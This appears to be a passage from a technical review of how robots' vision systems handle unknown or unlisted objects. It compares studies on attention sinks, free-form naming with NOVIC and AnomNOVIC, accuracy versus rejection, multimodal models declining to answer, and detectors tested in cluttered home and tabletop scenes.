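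Their remedy is to add neutral tokens, called attention sinks, to the text. The tokens absorb attention that has no better target, and the system discards any box it assigns to one of them. This raised the small LLMDet's score from 0.140 to 0.326 without retraining. Most of the remaining errors involved things that look alike, such as a pumpkin labelled "jack-o'-lantern". The sinks therefore work well against labels that look nothing like the object, such as "tractor" for a dog, and probably less well against labels that resemble it, such as "cushion" for a cat.

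Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Omission*, tested what happens when a user lists only some of the objects in a picture. For each of 5,000 COCO photographs, they gave the detector eight of the 80 class names. In one photograph, Grounding DINO labelled an unlisted vase "bowl". Overall, the large version of Grounding DINO labelled 52% of unlisted objects as one of the eight listed classes, and the large version of LLMDet did so for 58%.

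Missing names also made the detectors worse at finding the listed objects. Grounding DINO's average precision on the eight listed classes was 72.0% when the text contained all 80 names and 55.8% when it contained only those eight. (A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.) Adding the names of other objects in the picture raised the 55.8% to 68.2%, even though the detector wasn't allowed to give those names as answers. Adding the same number of names of absent objects raised it only to 56.4%.

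A robot doesn't know in advance which names to add, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues use CLIP to pick the eight names, out of 1,203, that best match the whole picture. They drop any name closely related to a requested class, because adding "bullet train" can lower the score of a real train. They give the remaining names to the detector as context. The table compares this method with attention sinks.

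| Detector and remedy | Unlisted objects given a listed name, per 100 | Images with a false report of one absent class |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, none | 52.1 | 94.4% |
| Grounding DINO, sinks | 24.6 | 22.9% |
| Grounding DINO, scene names | 10.6 | 9.5% |
| Grounding DINO, both | 6.9 | 4.5% |
| LLMDet, none | 58.3 | 97.3% |
| LLMDet, sinks | 45.2 | 78.4% |
| LLMDet, scene names | 24.8 | 31.3% |
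| LLMDet, both | 20.5 | 25.3% |

These are the largest reductions among the cures that leave accuracy intact, and they support the idea that naming more of the scene prevents errors. However, the counts include every report with a score above 0.05, so many of the errors weren't confident to begin with. The system also leaves the vase out of its reports instead of marking it as unknown.

Some detectors do not have this problem. Of the 11 that Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared, OWLv2, YOLOE and WeDetect lost almost no accuracy with the short list. When the list shrank from 80 names to eight, LLMDet fell from first to fourth and WeDetect rose from third to first. The comparison shows only that detectors that keep their accuracy still find the listed objects, and they could still label the vase "bowl".

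More names aren't always better for the newer systems either. Adding scene names to a complete list of 80 lowered average precision by 2.3 points for Grounding DINO and 0.9 for LLMDet. The F1 score of Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, fell from 37.5% to 28.3% when its prompt contained all 80 names, although it could answer with only eight of them.

### Names left out while a robot adapts

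An incomplete list can cause lasting errors if a robot uses it to train itself. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that adapt to a new place using unlabelled pictures. The model labels the pictures with the names it has, then trains on the labels it is most confident in. If the list contains "cushion" but not "cat", some cats become training examples of cushions. When someone adds "cat" later, the adapted model still tends to call cats cushions.

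The method first groups the pictures by their embeddings, into twice as many groups as there are names, and trains on these groups as well. A group of cats can stay separate from the cushions without having a name. On a collection of textures, this improved accuracy on the omitted classes by 10 percentage points over the best earlier adaptation method. However, the method doesn't reject anything, and somebody still has to supply the missing names before the robot can use them.

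### Naming without a list

The next step is to let the model write the name itself. *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (Allgeuer, Ahrens and Wermter, 2024) presents NOVIC, a classifier that does this in about 26 milliseconds per picture. CLIP turns the picture into an embedding, and a small language network, the decoder, uses the embedding to write an English noun, one piece of a word at a time.

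To train the decoder without pictures, the researchers compiled a dictionary of 42,919 object nouns, generated millions of captions containing them, and trained the decoder to recover the noun from CLIP's embedding of each caption. Embeddings of pictures lie far from those of matching captions, at an angle of roughly 70 to 85 degrees, so the researchers added a lot of random noise during training. The noise forced the decoder to learn which parts of an embedding identify an object instead of memorizing where each caption lies.

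People then judged whether the names were correct, close or incorrect. On 272 varied photographs, most never published online, the best version scored 87.5%, with partial credit for close answers and for naming a secondary object. In one error, NOVIC labelled a sign reading "Aral" as "ara", a kind of macaw, because CLIP responds to spelling as well as appearance.

NOVIC's results on long vocabularies are also more encouraging than those of Miller and colleagues. With a modest CLIP model, training on all 42,919 nouns instead of the 11,897 more common ones lowered the score on these photographs from 78.9% to 74.0%. With a much stronger CLIP model, the score fell only from 87.1% to 86.4%. A large vocabulary seems to lower the score mainly when the embeddings don't separate the objects well.

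General-purpose language models that accept images can also name objects freely. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues tested several on ImageNet pictures with corrected labels in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). GPT-4o, from 2024, was right on 77.6% of pictures when naming freely and 82.4% when given the list of 1,000 classes. The newer Qwen3-VL did better without the list, at 76.7% compared with 74.4%. So a list doesn't always help, even when it contains the right answer.

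These figures don't show whether the models can recognize when no name fits. About 4% of the pictures contained nothing from the 1,000 classes, and Kisel and colleagues counted any answer to them as correct. They also converted each free answer to the nearest class name before scoring it.

A robot that is free to use any name can give a vague one instead of a wrong one. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) found that recent reasoning models gave mostly correct answers but tended to be generic, and warns that pushing a model towards specific names can produce more wrong ones. Vague names may suit a tidying robot well, since it can avoid picking up a cat if it identifies the cat only as an "animal".

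### AnomNOVIC

NOVIC names whole pictures, so a robot first needs to find the objects. In *Identifying the Unknown*, Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026) combined NOVIC with a detector that uses no class names. Their system, AnomNOVIC, runs on NICOL, a humanoid robot that works at a table.

The detector learned what the empty table looks like from 7,500 pictures, which NICOL took with its head and arms in different positions and under different lighting. In training, the researchers pasted between 2 and 25 small pictures of objects onto each image and taught a network to reproduce the table without them and to mark the pasted areas. When a real object is on the table, the network paints it out, and the difference between the camera image and the reconstruction shows where the object is. AnomNOVIC combines these differences with the areas the network marks to draw boxes, then cuts out each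 box and passes it to NOVIC. The final score is NOVIC's confidence in the name multiplied by the detector's confidence that something is there.

The main tests used 28 objects from 17 classes, on a plain table and on a table with familiar distractors that the detector had learned to ignore. A third test, Wild, used 48 rarer objects, such as a carabiner and an audio amplifier. The results table gives average precision, again requiring a box to overlap the true one by half, and for Wild the share of objects found and named correctly, with partial credit for close names. The version of AnomNOVIC shown uses an extra network to tighten its boxes.

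| System | Plain, free naming | Distractors, free naming | Plain, 17 names given | Distractors, 17 names given | Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-v2-X | – | – | 27.8% | 28.9% | – |
| OWLv2 B/16 | – | – | 24.2% | 42.9% | – |
| YOLOE-11L | 23.7% | 34.7% | 22.5% | 31.8% | 14.2% |
| AnomNOVIC | 46.6% | 57.5% | 66.7% | 72.5% | 76.6% |

AnomNOVIC was far better than the others in every test. Another version, retrained to favour nouns for objects the robot might encounter in its laboratory, reached 82.6% on Wild. YOLOE doesn't need a list from the user, but it chooses from 4,585 built-in tags, many of which don't name objects.

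The comparison favours AnomNOVIC, however, because its detector was trained on this table and the other systems were not. With tightened bounding boxes, its average precision on the plain table was 91.2% when the names didn't have to be right. Requiring a correct free-form name cut this to 46.6%, so finding the objects was much easier than naming them. Supplying the 17 names recovered nearly half of the loss, so a good list still helps when one exists.

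The method also needs a place whose normal appearance it can learn. Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter show a few successful examples with a moving camera inside an aircraft fuselage, and argue that a mobile robot could work in fixed rooms if the training pictures cover their normal variation. A living room varies more than a table, and the detector may treat a moved chair or a new rug as a new object. The detector also takes about half a second per image, even without tightening the boxes, which is slow for a moving robot.

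### Whether free naming removes confident errors

NOVIC has no answer that means "I don't know". Its training always requires a noun, so its dictionary acts like a very long query set. If it can't identify a potato ricer, it will still produce a name, perhaps "garlic press".

A wrong name is less likely to cause harm when the robot can choose from thousands of names. Suppose a tidying robot picks up only cushions, bags and shoes. If those are the only three names it can use, it will pick up a cat whichever name it chooses. With free naming, it leaves the cat alone if the label is "cat", "kitten" or even "rabbit", and picks it up only if the label means cushion, bag or shoe. This protection works even when the robot is confident in the wrong name, whereas most of the other methods depend on its confidence being low.

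This approach works only if the robot handles synonyms carefully. A cushion that NOVIC calls a "throw pillow" would stay on the floor unless the robot treats "throw pillow" and "cushion" as the same name. Converting each answer to the nearest listed name, as Kisel and colleagues did for scoring, would solve this problem, but it would again force the robot to give the cat one of the three listed names, because one of them is always nearest to "cat". A fixed list of synonyms would be safer, as would converting an answer only when it is similar enough to a listed name.

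None of these studies measured the systems' confidence in the free names that were wrong. Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter report that YOLOE made many false detections with high confidence on the Wild objects, even without a user's list, but they give no such count for AnomNOVIC. A robot that confidently labels a ricer "garlic press" could ignore it while tidying only cushions, but would bring it to someone who asked for the garlic press.

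## Does better recognition bring better rejection of unknown objects?

Many researchers assume that a recognizer that names known objects more accurately will also reject unknown ones better. If they are right, a robot builder can install the most accurate recognizer available and expect fewer errors such as labelling a cat "cushion". If they are wrong, the robot needs a separate mechanism for rejecting unknown objects.

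### The case for accuracy

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested whether classifiers that are better at recognizing known classes are also better at rejecting unknown ones. They used three methods to train a small network on standard picture collections, treating some classes as known and holding out the rest as unknown (six and four, respectively, for CIFAR-10). For each method and collection, they averaged the results over five such splits and compared accuracy on known classes with AUROC. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a rising straight line. One might have expected the opposite, since a very accurate classifier could fit its features so closely to the known classes that it handles everything else badly.

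That figure probably overstates the relation, because it pools collections that differ widely in difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to name and easy to separate from other digits, while the small photographs in TinyImageNet are hard to name and hard to separate. Pooling such collections would give a high correlation even if, within each collection, the more accurate networks were no better at rejecting unknown objects.

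Their second experiment avoids this problem, because every network had the same 1,000 known ImageNet classes. The unknown pictures came from two sets of 1,000 other categories, one close in meaning to the known classes and one distant. Across different network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for the close set and 0.63 for the distant one. Within the ResNet family it was at least 0.99 for both. A vision transformer didn't fit the trend, but its pretraining had included categories from the unknown sets.

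Vaze and colleagues also tested whether better training would improve rejection. They trained the small network for longer, altered the training pictures in more ways, and used label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC of plain confidence rose to 0.827, from a previously published 0.577. Replacing confidence with the maximum logit added only 0.003. A specialized open-set method with similarly improved training reached 0.825, so most of its published advantage over plain confidence came from better training.

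They suggest that calibration explains this. With unlimited training data, the usual training loss is lowest when a network's confidence equals its chance of being right. A network that makes fewer errors on new pictures is presumably closer to that ideal, so its low confidence should be a better sign that an object is unknown. The last step is weak, because calibration on known objects doesn't carry over to unknown ones. A simpler explanation is that recognition and rejection both benefit from richer features, which would fit Dietterich and Guyer's finding that 80 extra training classes improved rejection.

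Despite the high correlation, an accurate classifier can still have trouble telling unknown objects from known ones. A ResNet-50 that named 78.8% of known ImageNet pictures correctly had an AUROC of only 0.787 on the distant categories and 0.728 on the close ones. How closely the unknown objects resembled known ones mattered much more than how varied they were. Going from 1,000 unknown categories to 10,000 lowered AUROC by about 0.006, roughly a tenth of the difference between the distant and close sets. For a tidying robot, one cat that looks like a cushion may therefore be a bigger problem than many different kitchen tools that look like nothing it knows.

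*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) also reports that, among 525 ImageNet classifiers, those better at recognising known classes tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones. For each classifier, the researchers ranked unknown categories by the average confidence it gave them and used the ranking to build tests of increasing difficulty. On the hardest test, every classifier was close to guessing, partly because the test was built from the categories that misled that classifier most. But even the best classifiers had a thousand categories that misled them this badly. All 525 also labelled more than half of the pictures of viceroy butterflies "monarch", a known class that viceroys closely resemble.

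### Accuracy gained by changing the training

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, a later study by Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), reports that as accuracy rose, rejection improved on small collections but got worse on large ones.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports a more controlled test. It compares 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in training method, using 21 rejection scores and eight sets of unknown pictures. Up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, about 76%, more accurate networks tended to have a higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, so further accuracy brought no improvement and perhaps a slight decline.

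Even the rising part of the trend is doubtful evidence that higher accuracy improves rejection. Most of the networks below 76% accuracy were trained on images altered to fool them, which lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits. Their poor rejection may come from those narrow gaps rather than from their low accuracy.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the later decline to techniques such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training pictures. These techniques raise accuracy but narrow the range of the largest logits, so the values for known and unknown pictures overlap more. Vaze and colleagues had also altered their training pictures more heavily and seen a large gain, but their small network apparently had much more room to improve. The effect also depends on the score. Performance fell most for scores tuned to the features of an ordinarily trained network, such as ReAct, which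 cuts off unusually large feature values. It was steadier for scores based on distances or on broader statistics of the features.

Part of any correlation between accuracy and AUROC is automatic. The table shows how well three scores separated pictures of unknown objects from pictures of known objects, with separate results for known objects the network named correctly and those it misnamed. GRAM uses statistics of features from many layers.

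| Score | AUROC, correctly named | AUROC, misnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 |

A network's overall AUROC is the average of the two columns, weighted by its accuracy. With confidence as the score, an accuracy of 76% gives 0.852 and an accuracy of 86% gives 0.875. AUROC rises by 0.023 even if the network responds to unknown objects exactly as before. The more accurate network misnames fewer cushions with low confidence, and those were the known objects most easily mistaken for unknown ones. Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they counted only correctly named pictures, so this effect doesn't explain the whole pattern.

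Their study covers one network design and one training collection, so it doesn't test accuracy gains from larger networks and more data. Those do seem to improve rejection. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, a large pretrained transformer accepted far fewer near unknowns than a ResNet-50 did. But Li and colleagues' oracle, the detector trained on both known and unknown pictures, still made errors on the largest network they tried. A robot builder can reasonably expect better rejection of unknown objects from a better pretrained network, but not from a training recipe that adds a few points of accuracy to the same network.

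### Classifiers and detectors that match pictures to text

Miller and colleagues looked for the same relation in open-vocabulary models, using their test that removes the correct name from the query set. They measured rejection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all thresholds. The six classifiers ranked in the same order on accuracy and on this area. CLIP was lowest on both, with an area of 71.5%, and LanguageBind was highest, with an area of 80.7%.

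Here too, some of the relation is automatic, because all six models made the same number of open-set errors. A model with more correct answers therefore has higher precision even if its scores separate correct answers from those errors no better. AUROC doesn't have this bias, and it rose less, from 0.797 for CLIP to 0.839 for LanguageBind. The relation doesn't hold for a cautious robot. With a threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct, ALIGN kept 8.3% of its correct answers, while the more accurate ImageBind kept only 5.0%.

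The seven detectors showed no clear relation between recognition and rejection of unknown objects. In the table, average precision measures how well each detector recognizes the listed objects, and the other columns measure how well it separates them from open-set errors.

| Detector | Average precision | Area under precision-recall curve | Correct detections kept at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
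| ViLD | 46.4% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| RegionCLIP | 44.6% | 73.1% | 39.4% |
| OV-DETR | 43.0% | 75.8% | 47.3% |
| VLDet | 40.6% | 79.8% | 48.5% |
| Detic | 39.1% | 72.6% | 42.2% |
| OVR-CNN | 34.7% | 75.4% | 42.9% |
| CORA | 31.6% | 67.2% | 24.7% |

ViLD recognized listed objects best but was the worst at separating them from open-set errors. It evidently gave high scores to more of its errors than OV-DETR did. The large number of errors doesn't explain the poor separation, because OV-DETR made exactly as many and did far better in the last two columns.

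Seven detectors are too few to establish that no relation exists. The correlation between the first two columns is −0.16, but without ViLD it is 0.53. The table does show that a detector chosen for its average precision, the figure developers usually advertise, can be very poor at rejecting unknown objects. This result matters more for household robots than the orderly ranking of the classifiers, because they normally need a detector.

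### OODConceptBench

Better recognition can solve the problem only if newer models recognize more unusual things than older ones do. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 37 models that, like CLIP, compare pictures with text. They used OODConceptBench, released in October 2026, which contains 30,752 pictures, some from the web and some generated, for 560 phrases that describe unusual concepts. These include fictional things, items from particular cultures, fine textures and familiar things from odd viewpoints. A harder subset has 14,285 pictures.

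A model recognizes a concept if the similarity between the picture and the concept's phrase exceeds a threshold. Each model has its own threshold because similarity scales differ between models. Luo and colleagues took 2,000 ordinary pictures, including handwritten digits and pets, and found each one's highest similarity to any concept phrase. They set the threshold so that about 5% of these highest similarities exceeded it. To be recognized, a picture of an unusual object therefore has to match its own phrase better than about 95% of the ordinary pictures match any phrase.

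| Release year | Models | Recognized, all pictures | Recognized, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that later models aren't necessarily better, but the yearly averages are a poor guide to progress. The researchers chose the hard subset from pictures that a 2021 CLIP model matched poorly to the right phrase, which lowers the scores of that model and closely related ones. The 2023 average would be 46.2% without two very weak models, which scored 10.6% and 0.5%. The four models from 2025 are all versions of one modest-sized model, SigLIP2. They recognized 52.4% of the hard subset, compared with 44.9% for the original SigLIP models of 2023, which suggests steady but unspectacular progress. The best of all 37 models, a larger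 one from 2023, reached 59.6%.

These figures measure failure to recognize a concept, which is different from confidently misnaming it. Suppose the threshold is 0.29 and a picture of a potato ricer has a similarity of 0.25 to "potato ricer". The test counts this as a failure whether the model would call the ricer a "garlic press" or match it weakly to every name. In the second case, a robot could reject the object. If the similarity is instead 0.31 to "potato ricer" and 0.34 to "garlic press", the test counts a success, although the model would choose the wrong name.

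Luo and colleagues came closer to measuring rejection in a side experiment that treated photographs of cats and dogs as known and the benchmark pictures as unknown. AUROC was 0.830 for the full set and 0.831 for the hard subset, so the concepts that were harder to recognize were no harder to reject. But the result depended heavily on which pictures were treated as known. When these were the tiny photographs of CIFAR-100, AUROC was about 0.4, worse than guessing.

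### Whether multimodal models say "I don't know"

A general-purpose model that accepts pictures and text could answer that it doesn't know what an object is. Experiments from 2026 suggest that such models rarely do this unprompted, though they were tested with missing or altered evidence rather than unfamiliar objects.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) took exam questions with pictures, in subjects such as physics and medicine, and made about half of them unanswerable, for instance by masking part of the picture or rewriting the question. The models could decline to answer, but the ordinary prompt didn't emphasize this option. A second prompt included a warning about consequences for wrong answers.

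| Model | Declined unanswerable, ordinary prompt | Declined unanswerable, with warning | Answerable correct, ordinary prompt | Answerable correct, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |

The warning had a large effect and lowered Claude's accuracy by only one point, so the models had some ability to notice missing evidence but didn't use it by default. Stronger measures lowered accuracy more. When a second copy of Claude checked each answer, the system declined 82.9% of unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the others fell to 38.2%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

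Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked seven smaller, openly available models whether a named object was in a picture, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. With no picture at all, six of the models never chose "unknown", and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. With heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of the pictures and Gemma-3-12B for 78%, but four of the others did so for at most 3%.

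In another experiment, closer to the problem of the cat on the sofa, they replaced the named object in each picture with an unrelated one and asked the same question, without an "unknown" option. Six models still answered that the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases. The surroundings probably suggested the missing object, much as a sofa suggests a cushion. Greater size didn't help within the Qwen3-VL family. The smallest model made this mistake in 27% of cases and the largest in 35%, though their accuracy on the original questions was 95% and 96%.

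A clear photograph of a potato ricer differs from both situations, because nothing in it is missing or contradictory. A model might decline to answer when a picture is mostly noise and still call the ricer a "garlic press". Tests that remove the right answer from a list are more relevant. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test in which every question includes "None of the above", so a model can reject the other options. But even these tests can use familiar objects, and a model that recognizes a cat can easily rule out "cushion" and "bag".

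### A test that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would test recognizers of widely varying accuracy, including detectors, on household objects that were in none of their training data. Each recognizer would be shown every object twice, once with the correct name on its list of labels and once without. This would extend Miller and colleagues' design to objects that are unfamiliar as well as unlisted. For the first showing, the experimenters would have to train a copy of the recognizer on the new names, because it couldn't otherwise be expected to apply them correctly.

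Whether better recognition appears to improve rejection depends partly on the measure. *Dr. No* (2026) uses MM-UPD, a set of paired questions, to test whether models decline to answer. MM-UPD's dual accuracy measure credits a model only when it answers the solvable question correctly and declines its unsolvable twin. A model therefore can't score well by always declining, but better recognition alone can raise its score. Suppose a model names 60% of objects correctly and declines half of their twins, for a dual accuracy of 30%. A model that names 90% correctly and also declines half of their twins gets 45%, although it is no better at declining.

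The experiment should therefore report how often each recognizer declines to answer, counting only the objects it can name when the right name is listed. It should also set every threshold to accept the same share of correctly named known objects, and report near and far unknowns separately. If open-set errors on near unknowns, measured with the same simple score throughout, kept falling towards zero as recognition improved, better recognition would be enough. If they levelled off but a separate rejection mechanism on the same networks still reduced them, the robot would need that mechanism as well.

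## How well do the methods work in cluttered homes?

Most of the results so far come from photographs that people took, often in good light with one object near the middle. A tidying robot takes its own pictures, which may show a sofa from knee height with a blanket over half the cushion, or a shoe from directly above, and the curtains may be drawn.

A blanket over a cushion hides its familiar features, so the cushion looks more like an unknown object, as known objects did when Dietterich and Guyer blurred them. Dim light and odd angles can have the same effect. When objects touch, a detector may draw one box around both. If a cat is lying against a cushion, the cushion's features can then raise the cushion logit for the cat. Homes also contain many near unknowns, such as folded towels that look like cushions.

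### Photographs taken by a robot

Loghmani, Caputo and Vincze (2017), in *Recognizing Objects In-the-wild*, measured how well recognizers trained on ordinary pictures perform on images taken by a robot. In each of ten sessions, they spread about 30 everyday objects around an indoor space, where a wheeled robot patrolled for an hour and scanned the scene from four fixed points. They moved the objects between the robot's rounds and held the sessions on different days and at different times, so the light varied. The resulting dataset, ARID, has more than 6,000 labelled frames showing 153 objects from 51 classes.

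A ResNet-50 trained on web pictures correctly classified 95.6% of other web pictures, but only 38.8% of the robot's pictures of the same object classes. Training on the robot's own pictures raised the latter figure to 54.0%, when the test used different physical objects from those in training. To find out why accuracy was lower on the robot's pictures, Loghmani and colleagues tested the web-trained network on three separate groups of them. They then retrained it on web pictures they had resized or partly covered with random rectangles.

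| Robot pictures | Accuracy | Right class among the top five | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object small in the frame | 23.0% | 51.1% | 24.0% |
| Object partly hidden | 27.3% | 50.8% | 31.8% |
| Other objects close by | 55.8% | 77.7% | 54.3% |

The groups don't overlap, so the objects in the last row were fairly large and mostly visible. Loghmani and colleagues conclude that clutter itself is a secondary problem, which suggests that a pile of objects causes trouble mainly by hiding things. A mobile robot can often solve the worst problem, small size, by driving closer.

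The networks are old, and current ones would probably do much better. All the objects also belonged to known classes, so the experiment tested how well the networks named known objects, not how well they rejected unfamiliar ones. It still supports the earlier warning that a threshold set on one kind of picture may reject too many known objects in a home.

Newer collections separate the difficulties more carefully. *OpenLORIS-Object* (2019) varies light, occlusion, object size and clutter one at a time, with defined levels of difficulty, whereas ARID mixes them. *Persistent Homology Meets Object Unity* (2023) presents videos from two indoor environments, in bright and dim light, with three levels of occlusion. *EasyLabel* (2019) introduced OCID, which contains 96 cluttered scenes built from 89 objects, with each scene labelled from two viewpoints. OCID was designed to test segmentation, which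 means finding the outlines of objects. Researchers could use any of these collections to test rejection by leaving some classes out of training.

### Sorting objects on a table

Zhou and colleagues built a test of this kind from GraspNet, a collection of cluttered tabletop scenes made for research on robot grasping. They chose it because every object in it has a label. They treated 28 of its 88 classes as known and up to 60 as unknown.

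Their detector, Openset RCNN, changes Faster R-CNN in two places. To avoid learning to ignore unlabelled objects, it chooses candidate boxes by estimating how well each one fits an object of any kind:

s = √(c · b)

Here c measures how well the object is centred and b is the expected overlap between the box and the object. The detector then condenses each box's features into 256 numbers and measures their cosine distance from a learned prototype for each known class. Training pulls objects to within 0.05 of their own prototype and pushes them at least 0.95 away from the others. When the detector runs, it labels an object unknown if it is more than 0.09 from every prototype, and a softmax classifier classifies the rest.

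The table compares open-set errors on GraspNet and on ordinary photographs with 20 known and 60 unknown classes. OpenDet is an earlier detector that learns to predict the probability that an object is unknown.

| Detector | Errors, GraspNet | Errors, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 403,598 | 23,216 |
| Dropout sampling | 310,439 | 21,749 |
| OpenDet | 306,129 | 20,790 |
| Openset RCNN | 89,292 | 18,778 |

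Openset RCNN made 78% fewer errors than Faster R-CNN on the tabletop scenes but only 19% fewer on the photographs. The reduction in a living room would probably fall between these figures, since the room is more varied than a table but the robot can learn what it normally contains.

Most of the gain came from the prototypes. In a smaller GraspNet test, adding only the prototypes reduced errors from 254,027 to 69,339, while adding only the new box-finding method reduced them to 236,594. Adding both reduced them to 53,047. This is good evidence for drawing boundaries around known classes, at least when training and testing use similar scenes.

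The error counts are huge partly because GraspNet photographs each arrangement of objects from 256 viewpoints. The 38,912 images in the largest test show only 152 arrangements, and one misclassified object can account for hundreds of errors. Many of the errors also seem to have had low confidence scores. With the threshold set to find 80% of known objects, unknown objects lowered Faster R-CNN's precision on GraspNet by only about 0.25% and Openset RCNN's by 0.22%. A confidence threshold might therefore have removed many of the errors that the prototypes prevented.

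Zhou and colleagues also tried the detector on a robot arm with a gripper and a separate camera. The arm had to clear a table, putting known objects in one bin and unknown objects in another. The researchers ran five tasks, with 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 objects, five times each. Openset RCNN completed more of the work on average than OpenDet and another open-set method, PROSER.

This is one of the few experiments in which a robot acted on an "unknown" label. But each detector had only 25 runs, and mistakes did little harm compared with, for example, picking up a cat because of a wrong label. A separate system chose where to grip each object from its shape, so the arm could pick up a mislabeled object normally and would only put it in the wrong bin.

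### A competition robot and pictures of homes

In RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots, teams usually see the objects their robots must recognize only a few days before the competition. The organizers also include some objects that the teams never see in advance. Shiba, Ono and colleagues (2022), in *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2022 Team Description Paper*, write that few teams had tried to make their robots recognize these as unknown.

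One team scans each known object with a phone app and pastes views of it onto photographs of tables and shelves. With 15 objects and 306 backgrounds, this produces 400,000 labelled training pictures in 15 minutes, and training a YOLO detector on them takes about six hours. An owner could teach a household robot to recognise new objects in much the same way.

The system assigns the object in each box to a class, then relabels it "unknown" if its Mahalanobis distance to that class is too large.

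The team ran this system on a Toyota service robot at the World Robot Summit competition, WRS2020. The robot recognized some of the unknown objects as unknown, and the team won its category. This shows that a distance score can run on a working household robot. But Shiba and colleagues don't report how many unknown objects the robot encountered, how many it accepted or how many known objects it rejected, so its error rates can't be calculated. The win doesn't show that the rejections were good, because the robot also had to move, grasp and finish in time.

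*Failure-Aware Query Refinement for Reliable Open-Vocabulary Home-Robot Perception* (2026) has the largest of these tests on home scenes, with 9,740 pairs of an indoor picture and an object for the robot to find, but it measures something different from the others. Its system rewrites the text query and leaves the open-vocabulary detector, YOLOE, unchanged. The system classifies the detector's response as good, missing, weak or noisy. If the response isn't good, a language agent for that type of failure proposes new wording, and the system runs the detector again to check it.

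Better wording of the queries raised average precision from 65.1% to 76.7%, and the share of cases in which the top box was right from 61.3% to 75.0%. The top box was still wrong for one target in four, but the new wording removed about a third of the failures, which suggests that many of the original failures came from the query rather than the picture.

These figures measure how well a robot finds an object that someone has asked for, not how well it rejects unfamiliar ones. The two goals can conflict. If the owner asks for a garlic press and the drawer contains only a potato ricer, the robot should find nothing. A system that treats this as a failure and rewords its search may eventually find a description that matches the ricer.

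### "Unknown" reports that match no labelled object

Open-world detectors mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown", so that a person can name them later and the detector can learn the new classes.

In *DualMem*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked what three of these detectors were marking as "unknown". They used COCO photographs and treated some of the 80 labelled classes as unknown. The table shows what the "unknown" boxes contained in the first stage of the test, when the detectors knew the fewest classes.

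| Detector | Labelled unknown object | Known object | No labelled object | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROB | 9.1% | 23.9% | 46.3% | 20.8% |
| OW-DETR | 2.1% | 18.7% | 66.9% | 12.3% |
| HypOW | 9.6% | 22.5% | 46.2% | 21.6% |

Fewer than one in ten of the detectors' reports of unknown objects matched a labelled one. The detectors also missed most of the labelled unknown objects. PROB found 21.8% of them and OW-DETR found 2.0%. Researchers often rank open-world detectors by this percentage, called recall. A detector could get high recall by covering the picture with "unknown" boxes, but a robot that relied on it would keep stopping for patches of carpet. *Open-set object detection* (2024) argues that high recall doesn't show good detection, and that recall should be measured together with precision, the share of reports that are correct, over a range of thresholds.

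Xiao and colleagues traced part of the problem to the single objectness score that each detector gives a box. For PROB, this score separated unknown objects from background with an AUROC of only 0.642, while a linear classifier trained on the features behind the score reached 0.908. For the other two detectors, the AUROC was near 0.52 using the scores and above 0.85 using the features. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that classifiers similarly lose information from their features in the last step.

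DualMem is a filter that checks each "unknown" box again, using features from the open-vocabulary model SigLIP. It keeps two collections of examples, one of boxes around unknown objects and one of boxes around background. For each collection, it finds the 25 examples most similar to the new box and computes

ℓ = log[(1/25) Σ exp(similarity / 0.05)]

It removes the box if ℓ for the background collection exceeds ℓ for the object collection by more than a threshold. With only one example in each collection, similarities of 0.80 to background and 0.70 to an object would give ℓ values of 16 and 14. The difference is 2, so it would remove the box if the threshold were 1.

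The researchers set the threshold to remove 10% of correct "unknown" boxes in a separate set of examples. The table shows the test results.

| Detector | Background boxes per image, before | After | Correct "unknown" boxes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROB | 7.35 | 3.04 | 6.4% |
| OW-DETR | 2.83 | 1.56 | 7.5% |
| HypOW | 5.23 | 1.76 | 22.6% |

The filter removed about half or more of the background boxes. For HypOW, it also removed over twice as many correct boxes as planned, so a threshold chosen on one set of examples may not work as intended on another. Even after filtering, only about a quarter of PROB's "unknown" reports were correct.

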